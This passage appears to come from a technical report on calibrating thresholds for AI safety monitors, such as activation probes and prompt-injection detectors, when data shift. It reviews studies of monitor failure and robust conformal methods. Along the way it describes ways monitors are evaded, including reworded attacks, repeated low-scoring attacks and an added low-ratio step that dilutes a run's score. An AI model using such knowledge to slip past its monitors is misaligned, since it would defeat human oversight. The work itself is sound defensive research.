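ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents on a web application for managing customers, had too few harmless cases to certify a threshold for either target, although monitors ranked its cases fairly well.

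Models Under Pressure had a milder shortage of calibration cases. With 69 harmless cases, the highest calibration score was the only threshold that could be certified at a 5% false-alarm rate. It produced 0.7% false alarms on the test, far below the 5% allowed. More calibration cases would have let Gao lower the threshold and probably catch more than 64% of the high-stakes requests.

More calibration cases would help much less on LASR. At the 10% target, false alarms already took up most of the 10% allowed, and the monitor still missed more than a fifth of refusals. For the activation probe at the 5% target, dropping the 95% confidence margin raised detection only from 72% to 75%, because the scores of refused and accepted requests overlapped too much. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor did almost as well on the other 762, so memorisation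 doesn't explain its results.

AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test with ten attempts per case, is the clearest example of change between calibration and use. Gao set one activation probe's threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, which certified, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate of at most 8.92%. On the test, 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.67%) raised an alarm. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The text-based monitor did slightly worse, with 15 false alarms, so the failure wasn't specific to activation probes.

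The agent's model and settings stayed the same and only the users' tasks differed, which may be enough to explain the gap. AgentDojo combines each user task with several injections, and cases that share a task probably get similar scores. One hundred cases built on far fewer tasks therefore contain less independent information than the calculation assumes, just as 1,000 runs from 20 customers do. Large misses would then happen more than 0.17% of the time, even without any systematic change. Calibrating on more distinct tasks would help in a way that adding injections to the same tasks would not.

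The AgentDojo probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught no attacks at the 5% target averaged activations over the whole request, unlike the probe with 18.67% false alarms, which read only the last token. The averaging probe raised no false alarms at the 5% or 10% target, and caught only four of the 38 attacks at 10%. The lack of false alarms could be chance, because a threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores would raise none on 75 similar cases about 6% of the time. Adding a standard safety margin to every threshold would have reduced the last-token probe's false alarms, which were about twice what its certificate allowed on the same test, but it would also have raised the averaging probe's threshold, which was already too high to catch most attacks.

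The results also depended on the unit of analysis. Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case instead of ten. At the 10% target, the text-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 8.8% and detected 64% of attacks. Gao ran this check after the main results, on only 34 harmless cases and 14 attacks. False alarm rates also varied by type of task. At the 5% target, the text-based monitor flagged 2.67% of harmless cases overall but 14.29% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

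The AgentDojo test had 38 attack cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance, so it officially counts as having insufficient data. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests both used one layer of one fairly small model, and AgentDojo covered a single kind of attack. In the other two settings, Gao had seen earlier results before starting the analysis. None of the tests involved attackers who adapt to the monitor. The audit can't show how often monitors fail in general, and Gao says that activation monitors don't always fail. On Models Under Pressure, adding activations to the text raised detection at the 5% target from 38% to 64%.

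### Frozen thresholds on other datasets

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested threshold transfer more directly, using released prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on harmless standalone prompts, so that 1% of them would trigger false alarms, and left it unchanged on other datasets. In two of these datasets, the attack was an instruction hidden in an email or a table. Some hidden instructions inserted harmful text, such as a scam, and others changed the model's task, for example by making it answer in code or another language. The table below compares two of the detectors with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model that Biswas prompted to act as a judge.

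| Test data | ProtectAI-v2: missed / false alarms | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M): missed / false alarms | Qwen judge: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone injections (calibration data) | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 31.2% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.1% / 8.8% |
| Harmful text hidden in documents | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 46.7% / 0.1% |
| Task changes hidden in documents | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 80.5% / 0.1% |

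All three monitors missed many attacks on the data used to set their thresholds. They caught a larger share of the jailbreaks, but two of them also raised many more false alarms. On task changes hidden in documents, ProtectAI-v2 flagged about 31% of the attacks and 40% of the harmless documents. Its AUROC there was 0.424, slightly worse than guessing, so no threshold could make it useful.

The Qwen judge missed even more of the task changes, but for a different reason. Its AUROC on them was 0.909, and its false-alarm rate was a tenth of the target. Its scores had fallen, so t was now too high. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure. That is probably mostly right, since there was room to lower t, but an AUROC of 0.909 doesn't show how many attacks the judge would catch at exactly 1% false alarms.

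False alarms alone can show that a threshold has failed to transfer. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a monitor based on text similarity raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. If the replies were independent and later ones were of the same kind, the false-alarm rate would be below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. With new request templates and document formats, the monitor flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. An earlier test that reused the calibration templates had produced no false alarms. The strict threshold also cut detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to one.

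*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) found a similar gap for monitors that look for unsafe images. On average across seven models, thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave about 6% on new images from the same benchmark and 16.2% to 17.4% on a different benchmark. Turning the scores into more accurate probabilities first didn't help, as the rate on the second benchmark was then 17.4% to 19.5%.

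A single average over new data can hide failures in opposite directions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a detector that scored respectably overall on new subject areas but missed many attacks in code and flagged too much harmless legal text. Lowering the threshold t would cause more false alarms on legal text, and raising it would miss more attacks in code. Some harmless inputs in the benchmark also scored so far into the range of attacks that adjusting t would not stop them from being flagged.

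Many published detection rates don't measure whether thresholds transfer, because the researchers chose t on the same harmless cases they used for the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does this for its detection rates at 1% false alarms, and notes that doing so favours the detectors, since a company would have to choose t in advance.

### Updates to the monitored model

A probe can also fail when its inputs stay the same but the model underneath it changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. The study then tested the frozen probes after twelve kinds of model update, making 2,520 comparisons across different layers and training samples.

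Quantization updates, which store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, did little harm. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of comparisons, and no probe ended up below 0.70. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, did much more harm. When Duan used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons, whether the added weights stayed separate or were merged into the model. Fine-tuning a quantized model was worst, with AUROC falling that much in 54% of comparisons. About one probe in seven fell below 0.70 after each type of fine-tuning.

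Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons, followed by probes for harmful requests at 36% and high-stakes situations at 21%. Refusal probes had large drops in only 8%, even though some of the fine-tuning had retrained the model's refusals. Part of the damage to the personal-information probes may come from updates that taught the model to remove such information from text.

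Small drops in AUROC sometimes came with large drops in detection at low false-alarm rates. The median high-stakes probe lost 0.014 of AUROC, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 11.7 percentage points. Because the false-alarm rate is held fixed after each update, these figures measure how much the ranking worsened, not any error from keeping the old threshold t. A company that keeps its old threshold could do worse, as Kumar and colleagues found when false alarms tripled after they replaced their agent's planning model.

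The updated models still contained most of the information that the damaged probes had lost. When Duan retrained 42 of these probes on the updated models, the median probe regained 98% of the AUROC it had lost. Retraining needs labelled examples, but Duan also found a repair that works without labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations.

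Duan tried this realignment on 216 cases, of which 105 needed no repair. It repaired all of the other 111 by a lenient standard, which counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. Typical results were much better. Personal-information probes returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations failed, so the improvement came from matching the two models.

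Realignment restores the ranking without any new attacks, so it is attractive for a company that has few attack examples. It does need access to the old model or its stored activations. It also doesn't ensure that the old threshold t still gives the intended false-alarm rate, so the company should score some fresh harmless runs with the realigned probe. Duan tested only two fairly small models and simple linear probes.

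### Altered network traffic

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) shows how recalibrating can restore a monitor's guarantee without making the monitor useful again. Li trained language models to sort records of network traffic into five classes, including several types of attack. For each record, the system uses a conformal threshold to choose a set of labels that should include the true one 95% of the time.

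Li set this threshold on 300 unaltered records and tested it on 300 others with random changes to features an attacker can control, such as the number of packets sent. Li then recalibrated the threshold on records with the same kind of random changes.

| Dataset | Sets with the true label, old threshold | Sets with the true label, recalibrated | True label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 85% | 95% | 92% |
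| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39% | 95% | 32% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9% | 97% | 15% |

On HIKARI-2021, the recalibrated sets usually held about one label, because the model still ranked the true label first most of the time. On CIC-IDS-2018, they held an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels, which gives an analyst almost no information. The changes had scrambled the model's ranking, and a new threshold could compensate only by including nearly every label. By analogy, a monitor with a similarly scrambled ranking could reach a low miss rate only by raising alarms on most harmless runs.

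Li also tried to reuse the old data by giving more weight to unaltered records that resembled altered ones. This raised the share of prediction sets containing the true label to 90% on HIKARI-2021 and 51% on RT-IoT2022, but did not change it on CIC-IDS-2018. With larger changes to RT-IoT2022, the share was 16%, 73% and 64% in three repetitions. Li attributes this to a handful of old records carrying almost all the weight, because so few resembled the new ones. A large calibration set can therefore contain very little information about new traffic.

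Recalibration worked because Li knew how the traffic would change and could generate examples. When an attacker could choose the changes after seeing the model's scores, only 76% to 88% of the sets contained the true label, even with the recalibrated threshold. A different approach was to train the model only on features that the attacker can't affect, directly or indirectly. On RT-IoT2022, none of 180 attempted attacks then changed the model's inputs, so none could change its output. However, accuracy on unaltered traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. The protection applies only to attackers who can't affect those features, and a coding agent may have few such features.

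### Which failures more data could cure

A shortage of harmless cases is the easiest of these failures to fix, because collecting more is enough as long as the cases are independent. ST-WebAgentBench needed 36 more harmless tasks to reach the 59 that a 5% target requires. A company with a million runs a day should always have enough, except perhaps for small groups of customers.

When harmless traffic has changed, the company needs data from the new traffic, and more of the old data won't help. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 curated instructions to set thresholds for 20 combinations of jailbreak detector and model. On one collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 exceeded their false-alarm target. For one of the detectors, a threshold set on an equally small sample of real prompts produced fewer false alarms, so sample size wasn't the problem. Thresholds also transferred more reliably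 between two collections of real prompts than from the curated instructions to either one.

Fixing the false alarms often lowered detection. For one probe on the model Vicuna, average detection fell from 77% with the curated threshold to 40% with the threshold from real prompts. The probe had reached 77% only with a false alarm rate above 5%. At a 1% target, none of the detectors that read the models' internal signals detected more than 42% of attacks on average, a weakness that calibration data can reveal but can't fix.

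However, a low detection rate does not always mean that scores overlap badly. On Llama-2, one detector caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at a 5.4% false alarm rate and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold t. A company that knew this might accept the extra false alarms, but it could find this out only by sampling that family.

Where scores do overlap, better training data may help. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that a common test for such probes was too easy. Text lengths and position in the conversation gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without the model's activations. They then added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data: the same conversations without the injection, and harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six models, the false alarm rate on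 conversations without injections fell from 41–80% to 4–27% at the default threshold.

Even with the extra examples, detection was not equally reliable across applications. The median detection rate for attacks that had fooled the agent was 95% in applications included in the probes' training data, with thresholds set on normal traffic. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the detection rate depended on the model and on how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold.

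Changes in the attacks are the hardest to fix with data. Google's researchers could fix the long-prompt failure because they knew to expect long prompts and could test for them. The rolling-window probe didn't even need long attacks in training. They also knew that attackers would reword their requests, but there are far more ways to reword a request than to lengthen it. Training on the stories Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote would probably help against similar stories, but perhaps not against other kinds of rewording.

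## Worst-case thresholds over a range of possible shifts

Nobody can list every way an attacker might reword a request, but the company can decide in advance how much change its threshold should withstand. It names an ambiguity set, the collection of future attack distributions it wants to guard against. It then chooses t so that the miss rate stays at or below beta for every distribution in the set:

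t = the lowest value of Quant(beta; Q) over all distributions Q in the set

Quant(beta; Q) is the beta quantile of Q. With beta at 10%, one attack in ten from Q scores at or below it.

If the ambiguity set contains only the red team's distribution, t is the 10% quantile of the red team's scores. If it contains every possible distribution, the company has to alarm on everything, which is the worst case from the argument about unsampled attacks. Useful sets lie between these extremes.

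### Mixtures of known attack families

The simplest ambiguity set contains every mixture of the attack families that the company has sampled. Suppose it has three families and a 10% miss target:

| Family | Threshold for 10% misses | False alarms at that threshold | Misses at t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.7 | 2% | 1% |
| Data theft | 0.6 | 5% | 3% |
| Split tasks | 0.3 | 31% | 26% |

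In the last column, the company pools equal numbers of attacks from the three families and sets one threshold, t = 0.4, which misses 10% of the pooled attacks and gives 18% false alarms. If all future attacks were split tasks, it would miss 26%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure for image classifiers and for detectors of false answers from language models. A pooled threshold erred too often when hard groups became more common and was needlessly strict when easy groups did. The worst case is a test set drawn entirely from the hardest group.

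The company can use the strictest of the three family thresholds, 0.3. The miss rate is then at most 10% on each family, and therefore at most 10% on any mixture of them.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove a version that holds for finite samples. Adapted to attacks, the method gives each run one conformal p-value per family, based on how many of the family's calibration attacks score no higher than the run. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest of these p-values exceeds beta. With one score for all families, this is the same as using the strictest family threshold. The method also works if the company uses a different monitor for each family, but then a harmless run can set off any of them. Three monitors that each have a 2% false alarm rate would have a combined rate between 2% and 6%.

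Adding families doesn't increase the number of attacks the company needs from each one. With a 10% target and 95% confidence, 29 independent attacks per family are enough. Some family's miss rate can exceed 10% only if t is above the hardest family's true 10% quantile. Because t is never higher than the hardest family's own threshold, that threshold would also have to be above the quantile, which has a probability of at most 5%.

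The hardest family also determines the false-alarm rate. In the example, protecting against split tasks raises that rate from 5% to 31%, even if split tasks are rare. The company might do better to build a separate monitor for split tasks.

None of this helps against a fourth family of attacks, and the monitor could miss every attack in it at t = 0.3. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees beyond mixtures, but only if the new distribution puts no probability on cases that were impossible under every source, because the source data contain no information about those cases.

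### Balls around the calibration distribution

The company can instead use the set of all distributions within a chosen distance of one calibration distribution. This set is called a ball, and the distance is its radius.

The easiest ball to interpret uses total variation distance. A total variation ball of radius rho contains every distribution you can get by replacing at most a fraction rho of the attacks with attacks of any kind. In the worst case, all the replacements get the lowest possible score and the monitor misses them. That leaves beta − rho of the company's miss target for the other attacks, so the company sets t = Quant(beta − rho).

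Many statisticians use f-divergences instead. If P is the calibration distribution and Q the future one, the divergence is

D(Q, P) = Σ P(x) × f(Q(x) / P(x))

where f is a convex function that equals zero when the ratio is 1. The chi-square divergence, for example, uses f(u) = ½(u − 1)². In a chi-square ball of radius R, an attack family with a share p of the calibration distribution can grow to a share of at most

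p + √(2R × p(1 − p))

or 100%, if that is smaller. With R = 0.1, a family can grow from 20% of attacks to 38%, or from 1% to 5.4%. A family with a share of zero stays at zero.

The same formula gives the worst-case miss rate if p is the share of calibration attacks that score at or below t. To keep misses at or below 10% for every distribution in the ball with R = 0.1, the company must choose a t that misses only 2.7% of the calibration attacks. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) proves that the worst-case quantile is always an ordinary quantile at a stricter level. That level depends on f, the radius and the target, but not on how the scores are distributed, so it is easy to calculate. Underestimating the radius weakens the guarantee gradually. If the true divergence were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the miss rate could reach 13%.

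Cauchois and colleagues use only functions f for which f(u)/u grows without limit as u grows, which is a serious limitation for unsampled attacks. The divergence is infinite if the shifted distribution Q gives any probability, however small, to an attack that the original distribution P rules out, so no ball of finite radius can include a distribution with such an attack. The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences both have this property. Total variation is also an f-divergence, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|, but its f(u)/u levels off at ½, so its balls do include distributions with new attacks.

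Cauchois and colleagues draw the ball around scores instead of records, which makes the limitation less severe. A new kind of attack can then lie inside the ball if its scores fall where calibration attacks also score. But attacks that score lower than any calibration attack could are still outside the ball, and the company most needs to worry about these.

### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases

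Total variation distance does not depend on how far scores move. If every attack scored 0.01 lower, the distance could be as large as 1, although the monitor would hardly be worse. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that treats small and large changes differently. In its ambiguity set, every score may move by up to epsilon, and a share rho of the scores may move by any amount. Setting epsilon to zero gives the total variation ball.

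The paper deals with prediction sets, where high scores cause the errors, and proves that the worst-case quantile is

Quant(level + rho) + epsilon

Misses come from low scores, so the company needs the mirror image. Let F(s) be the share of calibration attacks that score at or below s. Except for the share rho, a future attack scores at most epsilon lower than its calibration counterpart. The monitor can therefore miss it only if the counterpart scored at or below t + epsilon. Adding the share rho, all of which it may miss, gives

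worst-case miss rate = F(t + epsilon) + rho

For this to be at most beta, F(t + epsilon) must be at most beta − rho, so

t = Quant(beta − rho) − epsilon

With beta = 10%, rho = 4% and epsilon = 0.05, t is the 6% quantile of the attack scores minus 0.05. Suppose the company's 10% quantile is 0.40. With no allowance for change, that is the threshold, and it gives 18% false alarms. The table shows the effect of increasing rho with epsilon fixed at 0.05.

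| rho | Quantile used | Its value | Threshold t | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 24% |
| 2% | 8% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 28% |
| 4% | 6% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 34% |
| 6% | 4% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 43% |
| 8% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 62% |
| 10% | 0% | none | below every score | 100% |

When rho equals beta, the attacks that can move anywhere may use up the whole miss target. The company would then have to be certain that no other attack will ever score at or below t, which no finite sample can establish. Only alarming on everything is sure to meet the target. If rho is larger than beta, missing the relocated attacks would be enough to exceed the target. So a company with a 10% miss target can't get a useful guarantee if a new family with arbitrarily low scores might make up a tenth of future attacks.

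A new attack family doesn't count toward rho if its scores differ from those of known attacks by less than epsilon. The company could also apply the formula to each known family separately and take the lowest result, which would protect against mixtures of slightly altered families.

The formula needs a small correction when the company has only a sample of attacks. With 300 calibration attacks, the 6% quantile would leave 18 below the threshold before the company subtracts epsilon. Aolaritei and colleagues prove a correction that reduces this number to 16.

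For harmless traffic, the adjustment raises the threshold to t = Quant(1 − alpha + rho) + epsilon, where the quantile is taken over harmless scores. The company can't guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate once rho reaches 1%. It can meet both targets in the worst case only if the threshold from harmless traffic is no higher than the one from attacks. With its current monitor, t must be at least about 0.8 to keep false alarms to 1% and at most 0.40 to keep misses to 10%, so the company can't meet both targets even before allowing for any shift.

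### Choosing rho and epsilon

An engineer might prefer to specify how far the records themselves could change and calculate how far the scores could move. This is possible if the scoring function is k-Lipschitz, meaning that changing a record by a distance d changes its score by at most k × d. An allowance of d in the records then becomes an allowance of epsilon = k × d in the scores, and rho stays the same.

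The distance between two pictures can be the size of the change in their pixels, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two records of a coding agent's runs. Adding the word "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase may change nothing important. A language model's score may also jump after a tiny edit, which makes k very large and the guarantee useless. The company would probably have to choose epsilon directly, for instance by paraphrasing its red-team attacks and measuring how far their scores fall.

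Even for pictures, Aolaritei and colleagues found the Lipschitz condition hard to use. They tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of everyday objects (ImageNet), aiming to include the true label 90% of the time. They set thresholds on clean images, then added random noise of up to u to every pixel of the test images and replaced a share p of the labels with wrong ones. They set rho equal to p. For epsilon, the estimated Lipschitz constant gave a very loose bound because it reflected the score's steepest change anywhere, rather than how the score changes near real images. They used k = 2 instead because they found it was enough at every noise level.

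The ordinary conformal threshold's coverage fell further below 90% as the noise and label errors increased. The adjusted Lévy-Prokhorov threshold and a chi-square threshold both stayed valid in all the tests, but the researchers had to tune the chi-square radius separately for each setting. The two thresholds gave prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the Lévy-Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

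These tests confirm that the method works when its user knows the shift. The researchers had created the noise and the wrong labels, so they knew p and u exactly. A third test used photographs from wildlife cameras, where the shift was natural because the test images came from different cameras. The researchers tried many pairs of epsilon and rho, and some achieved 90% coverage with about seven of the 182 possible labels in each set. But the researchers could identify the good pairs only by checking the labels of the test images, and they leave automatic estimation to future work. The company would need labelled future attacks to identify good pairs this way.

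In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) state that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. They studied a simulated car that had to avoid two moving obstacles whose behaviour changed across ten environments. They estimated the radius in two ways, from a few examples of the new behaviour and from a theoretical bound on the error of the model that generated their calibration data. For an environment without examples, they suggest using data from the most similar environments.

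Both estimates kept coverage at the 90% target in all ten environments, with almost no collisions. Thresholds from fixed calibration data led to frequent collisions when the car couldn't correct its plan on the way. Thresholds from data generated for the current environment, with no added margin, also led to some collisions. The researchers trained their generator on five of the environments, and four of the other five lay between those used in training. They could also identify the car's environment by measuring the obstacles' sideways speed. Attack families don't lie along a line as these environments do, so the company can't interpolate between prompt injection and data theft to predict a third family.

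Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from the calibration data alone. They search for subsets with unusually high errors, such as all cases in which a feature lies within a certain range, and choose a radius large enough to protect most of these subsets. They reason that future data could shift at least as much as one part of the present data differs from the rest. The company could sensibly use this method on its red-team attacks to find a minimum radius, but it wouldn't learn how far an unsampled family lies from all the sampled ones.

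Past failures suggest how large these shifts can be. At a fixed threshold, rewriting attacks as stories raised the miss rate of the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected by 34 percentage points. Sampling error aside, the total variation distance between the two sets of scores must be at least that large, so with epsilon at zero, rho would have to be at least 34%, more than three times a 10% miss target. For the probe that averaged over long prompts, rho would have to be at least 85%. A larger epsilon might account for some of these changes, but it would lower t and cause more false alarms.

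The company can correct for the part of a change it can measure and keep its worst-case allowance for the rest. Ai and Ren (2024) reweight the calibration data to match a measurable change in the inputs, and use an f-divergence ball only for changes in how the outcome depends on those inputs. If many new customers write in Spanish, for example, the company could give Spanish messages more weight in the calibration data.

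### Huber's least favourable distributions

A company that can redesign its monitor can look for the scoring rule that does best in the worst case, as well as the best threshold for an existing score. In the earlier example with three warning signs and a 1% limit on false alarms, the best rule against either theft or sabotage detected hardly any of the other. A compromise rule raises an alarm on every upload to an unknown site and on a random half of mass deletions. It also gives 1% false alarms and detects 32.5% of theft and 31% of sabotage, so it detects at least 31% of any mixture of the two.

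No rule can guarantee much more, because if 51% of attacks are thefts and 49% are sabotage, even the best rule with 1% false alarms detects only about 31.8% of them. Statisticians call this mixture least favourable because it is the hardest one in the ambiguity set to detect. The best worst-case rule is also a best rule against this mixture, so finding the mixture turns the worst-case problem into an ordinary one. Yang and Jin find a similar structure for prediction sets. Their ideal score is a weighted sum of the known distributions' densities, and only the distributions hardest to cover get positive weight.

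The statistician Peter Huber solved the classical version of this problem in 1965. He assumed that each observation usually comes from a known distribution but has a small probability of coming from any other. This applies to both harmless and attack data, so a few harmless observations may look like attacks, and the reverse. Huber found the least favourable pair, which is the harmless distribution and the attack distribution that are hardest to tell apart under this assumption. The Neyman-Pearson test between these two has error rates that are no higher for any other allowed pair.

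That test is the usual ratio a(x)/h(x) with a cap at each end. Suppose a monitor treats the steps of a run as independent and multiplies their ratios. If eight steps are each three times as likely in an attack as in a harmless run, the product is 6,561. The attacker then adds one step with a ratio of 1/10,000, and the product falls to 0.66, so the run looks slightly more like a harmless one. If the monitor limits every ratio to between 1/3 and 3, the product is 2,187 even with the added step, and the run still looks like an attack. Capping matters much less when a monitor gives each run a single score, because it doesn't change the order of scores between the caps.

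The caps move closer together as the share of arbitrary observations grows. They meet once the two ambiguity sets overlap, and the observations then give the test no information. If the original distributions have a total variation distance of 0.2, like the company's three score bands, the sets overlap when a sixth of the observations on each side can be arbitrary.

### Is the radius arbitrary?

Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of divergence and radius a longstanding problem. A critic could go further and say that the ambiguity set adds nothing to an ordinary threshold. For any t that misses less than 10% of calibration attacks, the company can work backward and find a rho that justifies it:

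rho = beta − F(t + epsilon)

A team could pick the threshold t because its false alarm rate is acceptable, then report the matching radius rho as if it had chosen the radius on principle. In the table, raising rho from 4% to 8% nearly doubles the false alarm rate, from 34% to 62%, and nothing in the calibration set shows which value is right.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to choose the radius, which require different amounts of evidence. One can make the ball large enough to contain the unknown distribution with high confidence, select the radius by validation, or treat it as a setting that balances caution against its downsides. The first method accounts for the limited size of a sample, but not for future changes in the attacks. The paper also warns that converting the small correction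 in ordinary conformal prediction into a radius doesn't generally certify that the true distribution lies inside the ball.

Setting a threshold directly from red-team scores means using a radius of zero. This assumes that future attacks will have exactly the same score distribution as the red team's, which is almost certainly false. Distributions shift even when people try to prevent it. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models' accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

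Working backward can also be useful if the company is open about it. With t = 0.28, it could report that misses will stay at or below 10% if at most 4% of attacks are entirely unlike the red team's and the rest score at most 0.05 lower. Others can dispute that claim, and a second red team can test it. If clearly more than 10% of the second team's attacks score at or below 0.28, the allowance was too small for that team. A passing result would be weaker evidence, since real attackers may differ from both teams.

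The reply to the critic is therefore convincing for changes that the company sees repeatedly. If the company measures how far harmless scores moved after each of its last ten model updates, it has some basis for setting an allowance for the eleventh. It has no such record for new attack families, and must still assume that fewer than one attack in ten will score far below the known ones. As in the earlier example of reuse, a single attacker can make that assumption false by repeating one low-scoring attack.

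## Thresholds that adjust during deployment

A worst-case threshold allows in advance for changes that may never happen. The company could instead adjust t as its traffic changes. It can reweight its old calibration cases to resemble current traffic, or move t slightly after every run, depending on whether the run raised an alarm. Both methods can keep false alarms near their target without samples of attacks, but neither can limit how many attacks the monitor misses unless the company has labelled attacks.

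### Reweighting old cases

Suppose the company calibrated on 900 harmless runs from English-speaking customers and 100 from Spanish-speaking ones, and half its traffic is now in Spanish. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for such a change without labelling any new cases. Each old case x gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x under current traffic / probability of x under old traffic

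An English run gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a Spanish run gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weights in each group add up to 500, so the reweighted calibration set is half Spanish. For each new run, the company then does the following:

1. Compute the new run's weight in the same way, and divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.
2. Treat the new run's score as infinitely high for the moment.
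3. Set t to the lowest calibration score for which the runs above it, including the new one, have a combined weight of at most alpha.
4. Raise an alarm if the new run's real score is above t.

If traffic hasn't changed, every weight is 1 and this is ordinary split conformal calibration. In the example, a new Spanish run brings the total weight to 1,005, so with a 1% target the runs above t can together weigh at most 10.05. The new run uses up 5 of that, which leaves room for one Spanish calibration run or nine English ones.

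The false-alarm rate is then at most alpha on average, provided the weights are right and only the mix of runs has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the second condition as the notion of what is normal staying the same. Here the weights depend only on language, so this condition requires harmless Spanish runs to score as they did before.

As Li found with network traffic, reweighting can also make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

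(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the company, this gives an effective size of 360, so its 1,000 runs are about as informative as 360 runs of current traffic. *Beyond Validity* (2026) warns against relying on this number alone, because two calibration sets with the same effective size can have their most heavily weighted cases at different scores, which leads to different thresholds.

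The company would usually have to estimate the weights, which it can do by training a classifier to tell current runs from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a run probability p of being current, that run's weight is p/(1 − p). The company doesn't need to know which current runs are harmless, although any attacks among them will slightly distort the weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested both exact and estimated weights on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They set prediction intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time, then changed the mix of test cases. Ordinary intervals then contained it 82.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% using exact weights and 91.0% using estimated weights. But the data had only five features, and the researchers had created the change themselves, so they knew the old cases covered the range of the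 new ones.

The same method can't correct the miss rate for unsampled attacks. To reweight its red-team attacks, the company would need to know how common each kind is among current attacks, and it has no sample of those.

### Traffic with no old counterpart

Weighting old cases can't make up for cases that are missing. Suppose the company lets its agent use a web browser for the first time, and a tenth of current runs do so. No old run used a browser, so the ratio for a browser run has zero in its denominator. The old runs don't show how harmless browser runs score, no matter how the company weights them. The theorem excludes this situation by requiring that everything possible in current traffic was also possible in the old traffic.

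Runs that were only rare before cause a different problem. If a new run's own share of the total weight is more than alpha, no finite threshold works and t becomes infinite, as *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains. In the company's example, this happens to any run with a weight above about 10. A run with an infinite threshold can't raise an alarm however suspicious it looks, so the runs least like the calibration data would escape the monitor. By contrast, an infinite threshold is cautious when the output is a set of possible labels, because the set then includes every label. As when it has too few calibration runs, the company should treat the threshold as missing and handle these runs some other way.

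The weights also have to be estimated, and *KMM-CP* (2026) shows why a classifier's estimates become unstable where old runs are scarce and current ones are common. If the classifier gives an old run a 0.999 probability of being current when the right value is 0.99, the run's weight is 999 instead of 99, and it counts for as much as the rest of the calibration set. In the wing-section test, one type of classifier gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes limiting the weights from the start and aiming for a slightly stricter target to offset the resulting error. This prevents a handful of runs from determining t, but it adds no information about the runs missing from the old data.

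### Weight collapse in safety classifiers

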